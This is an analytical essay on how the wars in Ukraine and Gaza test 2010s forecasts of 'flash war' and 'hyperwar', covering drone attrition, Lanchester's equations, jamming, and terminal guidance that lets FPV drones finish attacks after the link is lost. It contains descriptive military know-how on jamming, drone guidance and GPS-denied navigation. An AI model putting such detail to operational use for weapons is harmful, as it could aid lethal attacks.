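# How the wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed ideas of machine-speed war

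## What flash war and hyperwar predicted before 2022

Machine-speed war is fighting in which decisions come faster than people can follow or correct them. In the 2010s, strategic writers in the United States gave the idea two names, "flash war" and "hyperwar". A flash war starts or escalates because opposing automated systems react to each other too quickly for anyone to step in. In a hyperwar, people make almost none of the decisions, and proponents of the idea expected the side with the better artificial intelligence (AI) to win. Both ideas were forecasts based on little evidence from combat. Analysts could later compare these forecasts with two large wars, in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and in Gaza from October 2023.

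Both forecasts assume autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The US Defense Department adopted a definition of this kind in 2012, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) uses it to examine how such weapons might unsettle relations between rival powers.

Three stock phrases describe a person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a supervisor halts it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch it and stop it in time. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the subject at the Pentagon, argued that the danger of an automated system depends on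 how much harm it can do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. That harm grows if a weapon fires faster or its crew takes longer to notice the fault.

### Flash war

Scharre used the stock market as his model of machines acting faster than people can correct them. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a leading index of US shares, fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, blamed a program that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and the price collapsed. Other researchers disputed that account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concluded that automated trading had at least made the crash worse.

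The comparison with war depends on secrecy. Trading firms hide their algorithms because rivals could exploit a program they can predict, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will behave together. Armies have the same problem, and they also face an enemy who is actively trying to make their systems fail.

After the crash, regulators turned to circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Regulators can impose these halts because they have authority over the traders, but in war, as Scharre put it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The nearest substitute he could offer was a human in the loop who must approve each shot, so that one failure does not lead to the next. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has since published a proposal for automatic circuit breakers on the battlefield, which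 would restrict AI systems once fighting passed a set intensity. An army could build these into its own forces, but with no one to enforce their use, it could not be sure that the enemy's would engage too.

Scharre's 2016 study combines these points into a forecast. Competition pushes each side to act faster, which requires more automation, and the automation speeds up the battle again. At some point an unexpected interaction between the systems, or a hack, starts a flash war. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre granted that faster reactions bring a clear military advantage but judged that the effects could be catastrophic.

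But in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk about his book of that name, Scharre called a flash war between physical machines "probably not that plausible". Robots at sea might open fire on each other because each navy had programmed its own to resist seizure, but vehicles take time to move, and people could at least begin to react. He thought the danger was much greater in computer networks, where hostile programs can respond to each other in milliseconds. Four years before the invasion of Ukraine, Scharre already doubted the version of flash war that a war of drones and artillery could most directly test.

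### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Hyperwar was both a forecast and a call to action. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, wrote "On Hyperwar" for the July 2017 issue of the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In the Second World War, the word had referred to fighting in many theatres at once. Allen and Husain redefined it as a conflict where "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes this definition, and *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from Husain and Allen's later book, repeats it.

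The US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised the OODA loop, a four-step model of decision-making in combat: observe, orient, decide, act. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other responds to a situation that has already changed. In an interview for Fifth Domain's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain described the aim as shrinking the cycle "to nothingness".

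Husain and Allen attributed the advantage to the limits of human commanders, who can attend to only so much at once and fall back on instinct when they tire. Software does not tire, and an army could make an almost unlimited number of decisions by copying it onto cheap hardware. They expected this to change how armies concentrate force. A large group of sensors and weapons could gather at one point, strike before the enemy had time to reinforce it, then scatter and do the same elsewhere, so that a small force might neutralise a much larger one.

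Husain told Fifth Domain that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that a human might still be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He warned that reducing human control too far, too soon would compromise safety, but that keeping too much would leave American forces at the mercy of an enemy that could decide and act faster. He advised policymakers that the United States must be the best at AI research and at using AI. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) still presented the issue as one of keeping a competitive edge. Allen and Husain had a commercial stake in that advice, since Husain ran SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board.

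They had also loosened the definition by then. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they wrote that hyperwar is "not defined by autonomous weapons alone". Its speed would come in almost equal parts from AI analysis of intelligence and from AI decision-support systems. These systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions to people, who formally decide. A war in which officers used software to approve targets faster would therefore fit the 2018 definition but fall well short of the 2017 one.

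Some Chinese military writers made a similar forecast. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) drew on a wide range of Chinese-language sources and found thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania found no consensus on this idea. She thought the PLA's habit of holding decisions at the top could favor or hinder automation, since leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer machines or might refuse to give up any control.

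Scharre, Allen and Husain agree that competition for speed drives automation, but they disagree about where it leads. In Scharre's flash war, two sides' machines react to each other and both sides lose control. He therefore recommends restraint, common international rules and human approval wherever communications allow it. Allen and Husain's hyperwar requires only that one side be faster than the other, and the slower side's remedy is to catch up.

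### Four kinds of speed

These writers do not always mean the same thing by speed. Flash war depends on reaction speed, which is how fast a system responds to an enemy action during an engagement, as when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile seconds before impact.

Kill-chain time, by contrast, is how long a force takes to go from detecting one target to striking it. The kill chain itself is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. A crew that spots a mobile missile launcher, for instance, has to hit it before it drives away. An army could cut its kill-chain time from an hour to ten minutes with people still making every decision.

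Target throughput is the number of targets that a force can identify, approve and strike in a given period. If software that sorts drone footage lets a force strike a hundred targets a day instead of ten, throughput has risen tenfold, even if each strike takes as long as before. Husain described a limit on throughput when he told Fifth Domain that armies can deploy huge numbers of sensors but still need people for much of the grunt work of reading them.

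Adaptation speed is how fast a force changes its equipment, software and tactics in response to the enemy, such as by moving its drones to new radio frequencies once the old ones are jammed. It is measured in days, months or years, so it is not machine speed in Scharre's sense, but it was part of the idea of hyperwar early on. In a 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain argued that new software could renew old weapons without long engineering cycles. A 2019 essay, also from the U.S. Naval Institute, called for the armed forces to update aircraft as quickly as video game companies launch games.

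A force can be fast in one of these respects and slow in the others. If a headquarters approves a hundred targets a day, that is not evidence that opposing machines could start a war between themselves.

### Four premises that evidence can test

Laid out as a sequence of events, the prediction has four premises:

1. Weapons that choose and attack targets themselves become common.
2. Competition for faster reactions pushes people out of the loop.
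3. Opposing machines then interact too fast for people to intervene.
4. The result is escalation, or a military decision, that nobody chose.

The flash war prediction requires every step in the sequence to happen. The 2017 version of hyperwar requires only that such weapons spread and that people become less involved in decisions, but it also includes the claim that the faster side wins.

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The clearest exception was the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle for up to two and a half hours and search hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars whose locations are not known beforehand. The US Navy had fielded a similar weapon in the 1980s, a Tomahawk missile that hunted for Soviet ships over the horizon, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that, according to people familiar with the missile, the reason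 was practical. A ship carries few of these expensive missiles, and it made little sense to launch one without knowing where the enemy was. That objection is weaker for a drone that returns when it finds no target. Altmann and Sauer expected cheap civilian parts to further speed the spread of autonomous weapons, and pointed to the laser sensors of self-driving cars, which had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

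If forces field large numbers of weapons that search an area and pick their own targets, that would confirm the predicted spread of autonomous weapons. Vast numbers of drones whose targets people still choose would count against it. Those include drones with terminal guidance (onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch of flight), as long as a pilot has marked the target.

Missile defence is the one field where the need for speed had displaced human approval of each shot well before 2022. Since the 1980s, armed forces have operated systems such as the Phalanx naval gun and the Patriot and Aegis missile systems, which have automatic modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle manually. At least 30 countries had such systems by 2018, Scharre told the Carnegie Council. The case is narrow because the crew supervises the weapon and can shut it down, so the human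 is on the loop, not out of it. Altmann and Sauer add that these weapons are stationary or fixed on ships and trailers, fire at inanimate targets and repeat pre-programmed actions in a fairly controlled setting.

Even there the record is uneven. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them, which Scharre examines at length. In the first, the system mistook a British Tornado for a hostile missile and the operator authorised the shot. Army researchers blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the second, the crew readied the battery against a missile that did not exist, unaware or forgetting that the battery was set to fire automatically. Human approval alone did little to ensure safety, though the crews did regain control before the errors multiplied.

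It was unclear whether the same pressure would reach weapons beyond missile defence. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction time. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force a rethink, in remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer. Evidence for the premise would be armies dropping human approval specifically because waiting for it loses them engagements. Scharre himself thought lost communications were a likelier reason to want a fully autonomous weapon. If armies remove human approval because jamming has cut the radio link, autonomous weapons can spread without any race in reaction speed.

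The third premise requires a chain in which one side's automatic response triggers the other's, and so on. A Phalanx gun shooting at a missile is one machine responding to another, but it doesn't meet the premise because the exchange ends there. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* bases its case on the claim that no army could train for, test or truly foresee what two adversaries' systems would do to each other at speed. A chain that ran its course before either side's commanders could stop it would confirm the premise. An encounter that someone has time to stop counts against it, whether a person is at one end or machines are at both.

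Before 2022, the evidence on unintended escalation came from wargames and near misses. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also deliberately changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so some of the risk came from human choices. One exploratory game shows that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen with real commanders. Scharre dwells on a near miss from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The system had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

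To confirm this last premise, investigators would have to trace an attack, or a widening of a war, to automated systems that acted without an order. Escalation that a leader deliberately ordered would be evidence against it. Some cases are harder to classify. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war in 2024 that ends in a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. In their story, American and Chinese leaders authorise the exchange, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused it.

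## Drone mass and attrition in Ukraine

By December 2026 the war in Ukraine had lasted more than four and a half years, although Allen and Husain had expected speed to be decisive. Both armies flew huge numbers of drones and used AI software, but neither had defeated the other. They were fighting a war of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy people and equipment faster than the other can replace them.

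Russia gained about 4,100 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles, according to *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026), an article for the US Army War College. Many observers had expected the war to be decided that year. Ukraine's army chief put Russia's gains in 2026 even lower, at about 1,700 square kilometres, while Russia claimed 6,500, which is still only about 1 per cent of the country (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*).

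Monthly changes were smaller still. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front daily, assessed that Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres in October 2026 and lost about 167 (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). For November it found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, 2026). Mapmakers disagree about changes this small. The newsletter Jomini of the West counted a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November (*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026).

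### How the front works

Drones watch the front almost constantly. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines their video with data from satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports in one shared picture. Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that data now moves fast enough for forces to fire on a target within minutes, and sometimes seconds, of spotting it.

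As a result, anything that moves near the front is likely to be attacked. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu's report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a no-man's-land that reaches about 10 kilometres on either side of the line. It is dangerous for tanks, supply trucks, artillery and even a few soldiers on foot. In June 2026 Russian military bloggers gave a rough estimate that soldiers who reached certain parts of the front survived there for 20 to 35 minutes on average, CBS News reported in *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

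Ukraine holds this ground with very few soldiers. Kasapoglu describes fighting positions about 50 metres apart with two or three soldiers in each, or 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre. Germany had about 2,200 per kilometre on the Western Front in 1915, although that figure counts whole divisions and the Ukrainian one counts only the forward line. Ukraine partly makes up for this with depth. An infantry company of 60 to 200 soldiers may spread over three kilometres from front to rear, and Ukrainian units try to hit attackers while they are still 10 to 15 kilometres away.

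An army normally breaks through a defended line by gathering a superior force at one point. In Ukraine, drones spot the troops as they gather, and the force usually takes losses before it meets the enemy's infantry. Russia has largely given up big formations and instead sends groups of two to five men to slip between Ukrainian positions. Allen and Husain had assumed that machines could concentrate faster than an enemy could respond. On this front, the enemy responded before forces could concentrate, so short kill-chain times on both sides slowed the war.

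Drones are only part of the explanation. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive stalled before either army had as many drones as it would later. Bolton and Nagl attribute the failure to a well-prepared Russian defence, inexperienced Ukrainian brigades, too little mine clearing and weak air support. Surprise also remained possible despite constant surveillance. In August 2024, Ukrainian mechanised forces crossed into Russia's Kursk region with the help of jamming, cyber operations and massed drones. They caught the Russians unprepared but ultimately failed to hold the ground.

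The fighting at sea came closer to the forecast that a small force could neutralise a much larger one. By March 2022 Ukraine had almost no navy left. That October it began attacking Russian warships with small boats packed with explosives. According to Kasapoglu, by 2026 it had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 per cent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But this took years of attacks, and operators on shore steered the boats over satellite links.

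### Drone production, casualties and launches

Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, according to Zagorodnyuk, who adds that most were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles. Orders are the clearest indicator for 2026, though they don't show how many drones were delivered and don't include those supplied by volunteer groups. Ukraine's defence procurement agency said it had ordered 300 per cent more drones than in the previous year (four times as many), according to the Ukrainian site h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026).

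Estimates of drones' share of casualties are high but vary. Kasapoglu cites 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded on both sides in 2025. Zagorodnyuk credits Ukraine's drone units, about a fifth of its personnel, with more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes above 95 per cent in September 2026 (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). His figure measures strikes rather than casualties, and many strikes miss or hit equipment.

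Ukraine's Defence Ministry also publishes a running total of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones. In October 2026 it put the total since January at 302,000, with a peak of almost 34,000 in March, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says the true toll is higher because pilots count only losses verified in Delta, according to *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026). The count could also be too high, because a video may show a hit without showing how badly it hurt anyone, and the ministry belongs to one of the warring sides.

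The official numbers allow a rough check on the estimated shares. The ministry's verified count for 1 to 25 October was 27,829, or about 34,500 for the full month at the same pace. The Ukrainian General Staff put all Russian casualties in October at 54,400, so drones would account for about 63 per cent, less than the estimates above. The real share is higher if the verified count misses many hits or if the General Staff exaggerates the total. Drones probably cause well over half of Russian casualties, but the figures are too uncertain to support a more exact estimate.

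Russia's long-range drone attacks grew as well. By Kasapoglu's figures, it launched more than 8,000 attack drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026, a record at the time and about double the number in May 2025. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, counted 6,421 in November 2026, up from 5,984 in October. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down about 82 per cent of them. The newsletter presents its series as a count of night attacks, so it may not be comparable with the May total. Its missile figures also contain an obvious error, with more missiles shot down than launched.

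Ukraine does not publish how many drones it launches. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, a number that Owl Insight considers heavily manipulated.

### Why numbers mattered more than reaction speed

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a set of equations for how two forces wear each other down. His square law describes a fight in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Let A and B be the numbers on each side. Let a be the rate at which one unit of side A destroys enemy units, and b the same rate for side B. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

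dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. The two sides are equal when

aA² = bB²

This formula squares the number of units but not their effectiveness, because an extra unit adds fire and also gives the enemy another target, while making a unit shoot faster only adds fire.

Suppose side A has 100 units, and each fires twice as fast as an enemy unit with the same accuracy. Then a = 2 and b = 1, so to match side A, side B needs B² = 2 × 100² = 20,000, or about 141 units. Having about 41 per cent more units therefore cancels out a twofold advantage in firing speed. A side with half as many units as its enemy needs each unit to be four times as effective to break even.

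Faster reactions help in this model only if they lead to more kills, and other things raise the kill rate too. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that elite Ukrainian FPV pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time, and average ones perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. That roughly fourfold gap comes from skill and training, and under the square law it has the same effect as doubling the size of the force.

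Large numbers of cheap drones can defeat air defences that react quickly. A Patriot battery can respond within seconds, but Kasapoglu puts the cost of its most advanced interceptor at about $3.7 million and that of a Russian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $30,000. Russia can therefore buy more than 120 drones for the price of one interceptor. It sends them in large waves partly to use up Ukraine's supply of Western missiles, which a faster computer in the battery cannot replenish.

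The square law explains why numbers can outweigh speed, but it doesn't describe the war in Ukraine accurately, because it assumes that effectiveness is fixed, that all units on a side are alike and that neither side can adapt. Kasapoglu points out that a drone's value in Ukraine depends on the pilot, the terrain, the software and how heavily the enemy is jamming. It is also unclear what should count as a unit. An FPV drone flies once and explodes, so it is more like a shell than a soldier, and the crew that launches it is probably the better unit to count.

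Squaring the numbers also makes sense only if each unit can find a target. When soldiers are well hidden, extra attackers may just search the same empty fields. Lanchester had a second, linear law for fire into an area rather than at visible targets, in which doubling the rate of fire is worth exactly as much as doubling the numbers. The front in Ukraine has both kinds of fire, so the 41 per cent figure only illustrates the principle.

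The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, which a long war of attrition depends on. Ukraine's General Staff claimed a record 68,104 Russian casualties in November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. The economist Janis Kluge estimated that Russia signed up about 29,000 soldiers a month in the first nine months of that year, according to Smart and Pfarrer. If both numbers are right, Russia lost more than twice as many soldiers in November as it had recruited in an average month, although some of the wounded will return.

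### Precise mass

For most of the twentieth century, an army had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, Western armed forces chose accuracy and bought small numbers of expensive guided weapons. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues that armies largely no longer face this choice and that war has entered an era of "precise mass". He told ChinaTalk that better AI, cheaper manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology let almost anyone strike accurately, at low cost and in large numbers.

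Ukraine's long-range drones are an example of precise mass. The main models from the manufacturer Fire Point cost up to $60,000 each, by Kasapoglu's account, and Ukraine can launch enough of them at once to overload the air defences around Moscow. In Lanchester's terms, precise mass increases both a force's numbers and its effectiveness.

Precise mass does not require drones to cooperate. Writers in the 2010s often imagined swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own attack, and Joshi asked Horowitz why these had not appeared. Horowitz replied that coordination takes communication, which an enemy can jam or hack. One person might instead oversee perhaps 50 weapons, each of which steers itself over the last two kilometres without contacting the rest. These weapons can overwhelm a defence without the fast interaction between machines that flash war involves.

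Analysts disagree about how far the lesson extends beyond Ukraine. Some see drones as a poor country's substitute for an air force. Kasapoglu partly agrees, writing that they make up for Ukraine's shortages of artillery, armour, aircraft and soldiers. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine turned to drones because of shortages, but he rejects the broader view because Iran's cheap drones have since caused trouble for American forces and their Gulf allies, which have modern aircraft. This shows that air superiority offers limited protection against cheap drones. It is still unknown whether two armies with strong air forces would also end up in a stalemate on the ground.

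### The race to adapt

Of the assumptions in Lanchester's equations, fixed effectiveness fits Ukraine worst. In a 1996 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, the physicist Andrew Ilachinski argued that such models work only under narrow conditions, and that combat is better understood as many semi-independent groups adapting to one another. Kasapoglu finds that this view of combat describes the drone war well.

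In late 2022 Russia began sending waves of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine first shot them down with its existing missile systems, which worked but cost far more than the drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheaper defence Ukraine had built by 2025, which combined acoustic and other passive sensors, mobile teams with guns, and small interceptor drones.

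Russia then used the Starlink satellite network to control drones by live video over long distances, until Ukraine restricted that access in February 2026. It also fitted drones with jet engines, which made them faster and harder to intercept. By November 2026, about 44 per cent of the drones Russia launched were jet-powered, according to Owl Insight. Ukraine shot down 2,062 of 2,809 jet-powered drones, or 73 per cent, and 89 per cent of the others. The gap suggests that jet engines helped drones evade Ukraine's defences, but the other drones include decoys, and one month of data is too little to be sure.

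That contest ran over four years, but changes nearer the front came faster. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* quotes Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on a "six week learning cycle". When jammers cut the radio links between pilots and drones, both sides began flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The method spread in 2024. As drones became good at finding vehicles, Russian troops started moving supplies with donkeys and horses, and Ukrainians used handcarts.

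Ukraine adapts quickly because the people who use the drones also modify them. Many units have their own workshops and stocks of parts, and some run small research teams. They report problems directly to manufacturers and pass successful changes to other units over messaging apps. Zagorodnyuk writes that a change can take months, weeks or sometimes only days. This partly fulfils Allen and Husain's hopes for quick software updates, but many of the changes in Ukraine were to hardware, such as cables, engines and cages on vehicles.

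Neither side in Ukraine has kept its lead in drone warfare for long. Russia set up a specialist drone organisation, Rubicon, in August 2024, and it grew from about 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 by spring 2026. Bolton and Nagl write that Russia copied Ukraine's drone innovations and in some cases overtook them. Zagorodnyuk thinks the decisive advantage goes to the side that adapts fastest, but the war so far supports the weaker claim that each army needed to adapt to avoid defeat. Adapting did not bring victory against an enemy that was also adapting.

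In May 2025 Ukrainian drone specialists took part in Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops. According to accounts that Kasapoglu cites, a team of around ten Ukrainians "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in about half a day, against a force that moved as if nobody could see it. An exercise leaves out much of what happens in battle, but this one suggests that the stalemate in Ukraine depends on both armies having learned the same lessons, and that a war could be much quicker if only one side had learned them.

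### Assaults by machines alone

Ukrainian forces have attacked without infantry at least twice. In December 2024, near Kharkiv, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade used some ground robots to scout and clear mines and others to lay mines, with drones overhead. According to CSIS, the brigade called it the first documented ground assault by machines alone. In April 2026, Ukrainian units reportedly went further and captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots.

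"Machine-only" here means that the operators were out of the line of fire, not that the machines planned the attack or chose what to shoot at. Kasapoglu, who reports the April assault, writes that a human operator still flies or supervises the drone in most cases, while software helps with navigation, recognising objects and the final approach. Kostiuk and colleagues find that people keep control of lethal decisions and that ground robots are still experimental, partly because their communications often fail near the front. The attack still depended on the operators' decisions and on a working link to the machines.

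## Jamming as the main reason for autonomy in Ukraine

In forecasts of flash war and hyperwar, armies handed decisions to machines because people were too slow. Both armies in Ukraine made their drones more autonomous, but mainly because jamming cut the radio link between drones and their pilots. Scharre had thought lost communications were a more likely reason for full autonomy than a race for speed, and the war has mostly supported his view.

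If armies automate because they lose the link to their drones, software should take over where the signal fails, and pilots should keep control wherever engineers find a link that the enemy can't jam. If armies automate because people react too slowly, software should take over even where the link is perfect. Ukraine has examples of both, but autonomy there is far more often a response to a lost link.

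### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of an FPV drone watches video from its camera and steers by radio. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two ways Russian forces break that connection. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so they stop a drone on its final approach. Larger stations with powerful generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, and hills or buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

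Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack without a signal from the pilot. Manufacturers told Bondar that one of the most widely used systems was the VGI-9. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the signal strength. If the drone runs into jamming, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. When a target comes into view, the pilot checks it on a magnified part of the picture and locks on. The software then steers the drone into the target, even one moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to aim at thinner armour.

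A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100 and fits most common FPV drones. It consists of a camera and a small computer. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

The software controls only a short part of the flight. If a portable jammer has a range of 300 metres, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 11 seconds, so a pilot who locks on at the edge of the range hands over control for about that long. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack, just as nobody can call back an artillery shell after it is fired.

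### Hit rates with and without the software

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the evidence runs to the end of 2024. Front-line operators said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeeded only 10–15 per cent of the time, or 30–50 per cent with highly skilled pilots. With autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, the overall success rate rose from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Crews could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

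These figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, not the results of a controlled test. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the study doesn't report how many flights they are based on. Crews may also have saved the better drones for tanks and artillery, because the software works best against large targets. The study describes a three- to fourfold improvement, although a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent could be an increase of three and a half to eight times. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, since operators expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which might only disable a tank.

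Even if the true gain were half as large, the software would be worth buying. If Joshi's estimates of pilots' hit rates are right, it would let an ordinary crew perform about as well as the best pilots in the war.

A shortage of soldiers appears to be another motive for autonomy. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. The Ukrainian officers and officials whom Bondar interviewed said their main aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more of them. Neither jamming nor the shortage of soldiers has much to do with how fast an enemy machine reacts.

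Speed did matter for steering. Operators contended with signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves roughly 35 to 53 metres. The pilot may therefore need software to steer accurately at a fast vehicle. The delay limits how quickly a person can correct the drone's course, but the person still has time to decide whether to attack.

Bondar concluded that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. Some systems could recognise a target or fly without a pilot, but they typically did not find, select and attack a target entirely on their own. The main obstacle was that the AI was not good enough. Sensors failed in bad weather, and the software struggled with camouflaged or fast-moving targets. Ukrainian forces expected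 people to keep making the decision to attack, but wanted as much autonomy as possible in the rest of the kill chain.

### An illustration with 100 drones

A calculation with invented numbers shows why jamming makes terminal guidance so valuable. Suppose 100 drones get close enough for their pilots to see a target, and the pilots hit half the time when the link works. Without jamming, 50 drones hit. If jammers cut the link to 70 of the 100 drones on the final approach, those 70 miss and half of the other 30 hit, so only 15 drones hit.

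With terminal guidance, the link matters only until the pilot locks on. If 10 of the 70 jammed drones lose the link before then, 90 of the original 100 can continue. Of those, 72 reach their targets if the software hits 80 per cent of the time, and 45 if it is only as accurate as the pilots.

| Who steers the last stretch | Hits without jamming | Hits when 70 of 100 drones lose the link |
|---|---|---|
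| Pilot | 50 | 15 |
| Software as accurate as the pilot | 50 | 45 |
| Software that hits 80 per cent of the time | 80 | 72 |

The totals of 15 and 72 don't confirm the ranges that CSIS reports, because the assumed rates were chosen to produce totals within those ranges. The calculation is useful for comparing the two columns. The better software raises the number of hits by 60 per cent without jamming and multiplies it almost fivefold with jamming.

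In the jammed case, the better software adds 57 hits. At least 30 of these come from continuing the attack after the link fails, because software only as accurate as the pilots would add that many. Better accuracy alone would add 9, so the number credited to continuing the attack could be as high as 48. None of the gain requires anyone to choose a target more quickly.

### Navigation without satellite signals

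Long-range drones also have to navigate without reliable satellite positioning. A jammer can drown out GPS signals, and a spoofer can send false ones that lead a drone off course. Ukrainian drones bound for targets deep inside Russia must cross a belt of such equipment about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

Some drones use cameras to navigate despite jamming. The onboard computer compares the view below with stored satellite images and terrain data to locate the drone, and follows a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Another method, visual odometry, estimates how far a drone has moved from how the ground shifts between camera images, so it needs visible detail on the ground. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its reconnaissance drones could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, and that better software raised the limit to 300 metres.

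A drone can navigate by itself without choosing what to attack. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously, but operators mostly steered the final approach by hand. One operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission that identified the target and set out the flight minute by minute. Analysts and intelligence officers had picked the targets long before takeoff, so the strikes did not depend on quick decisions.

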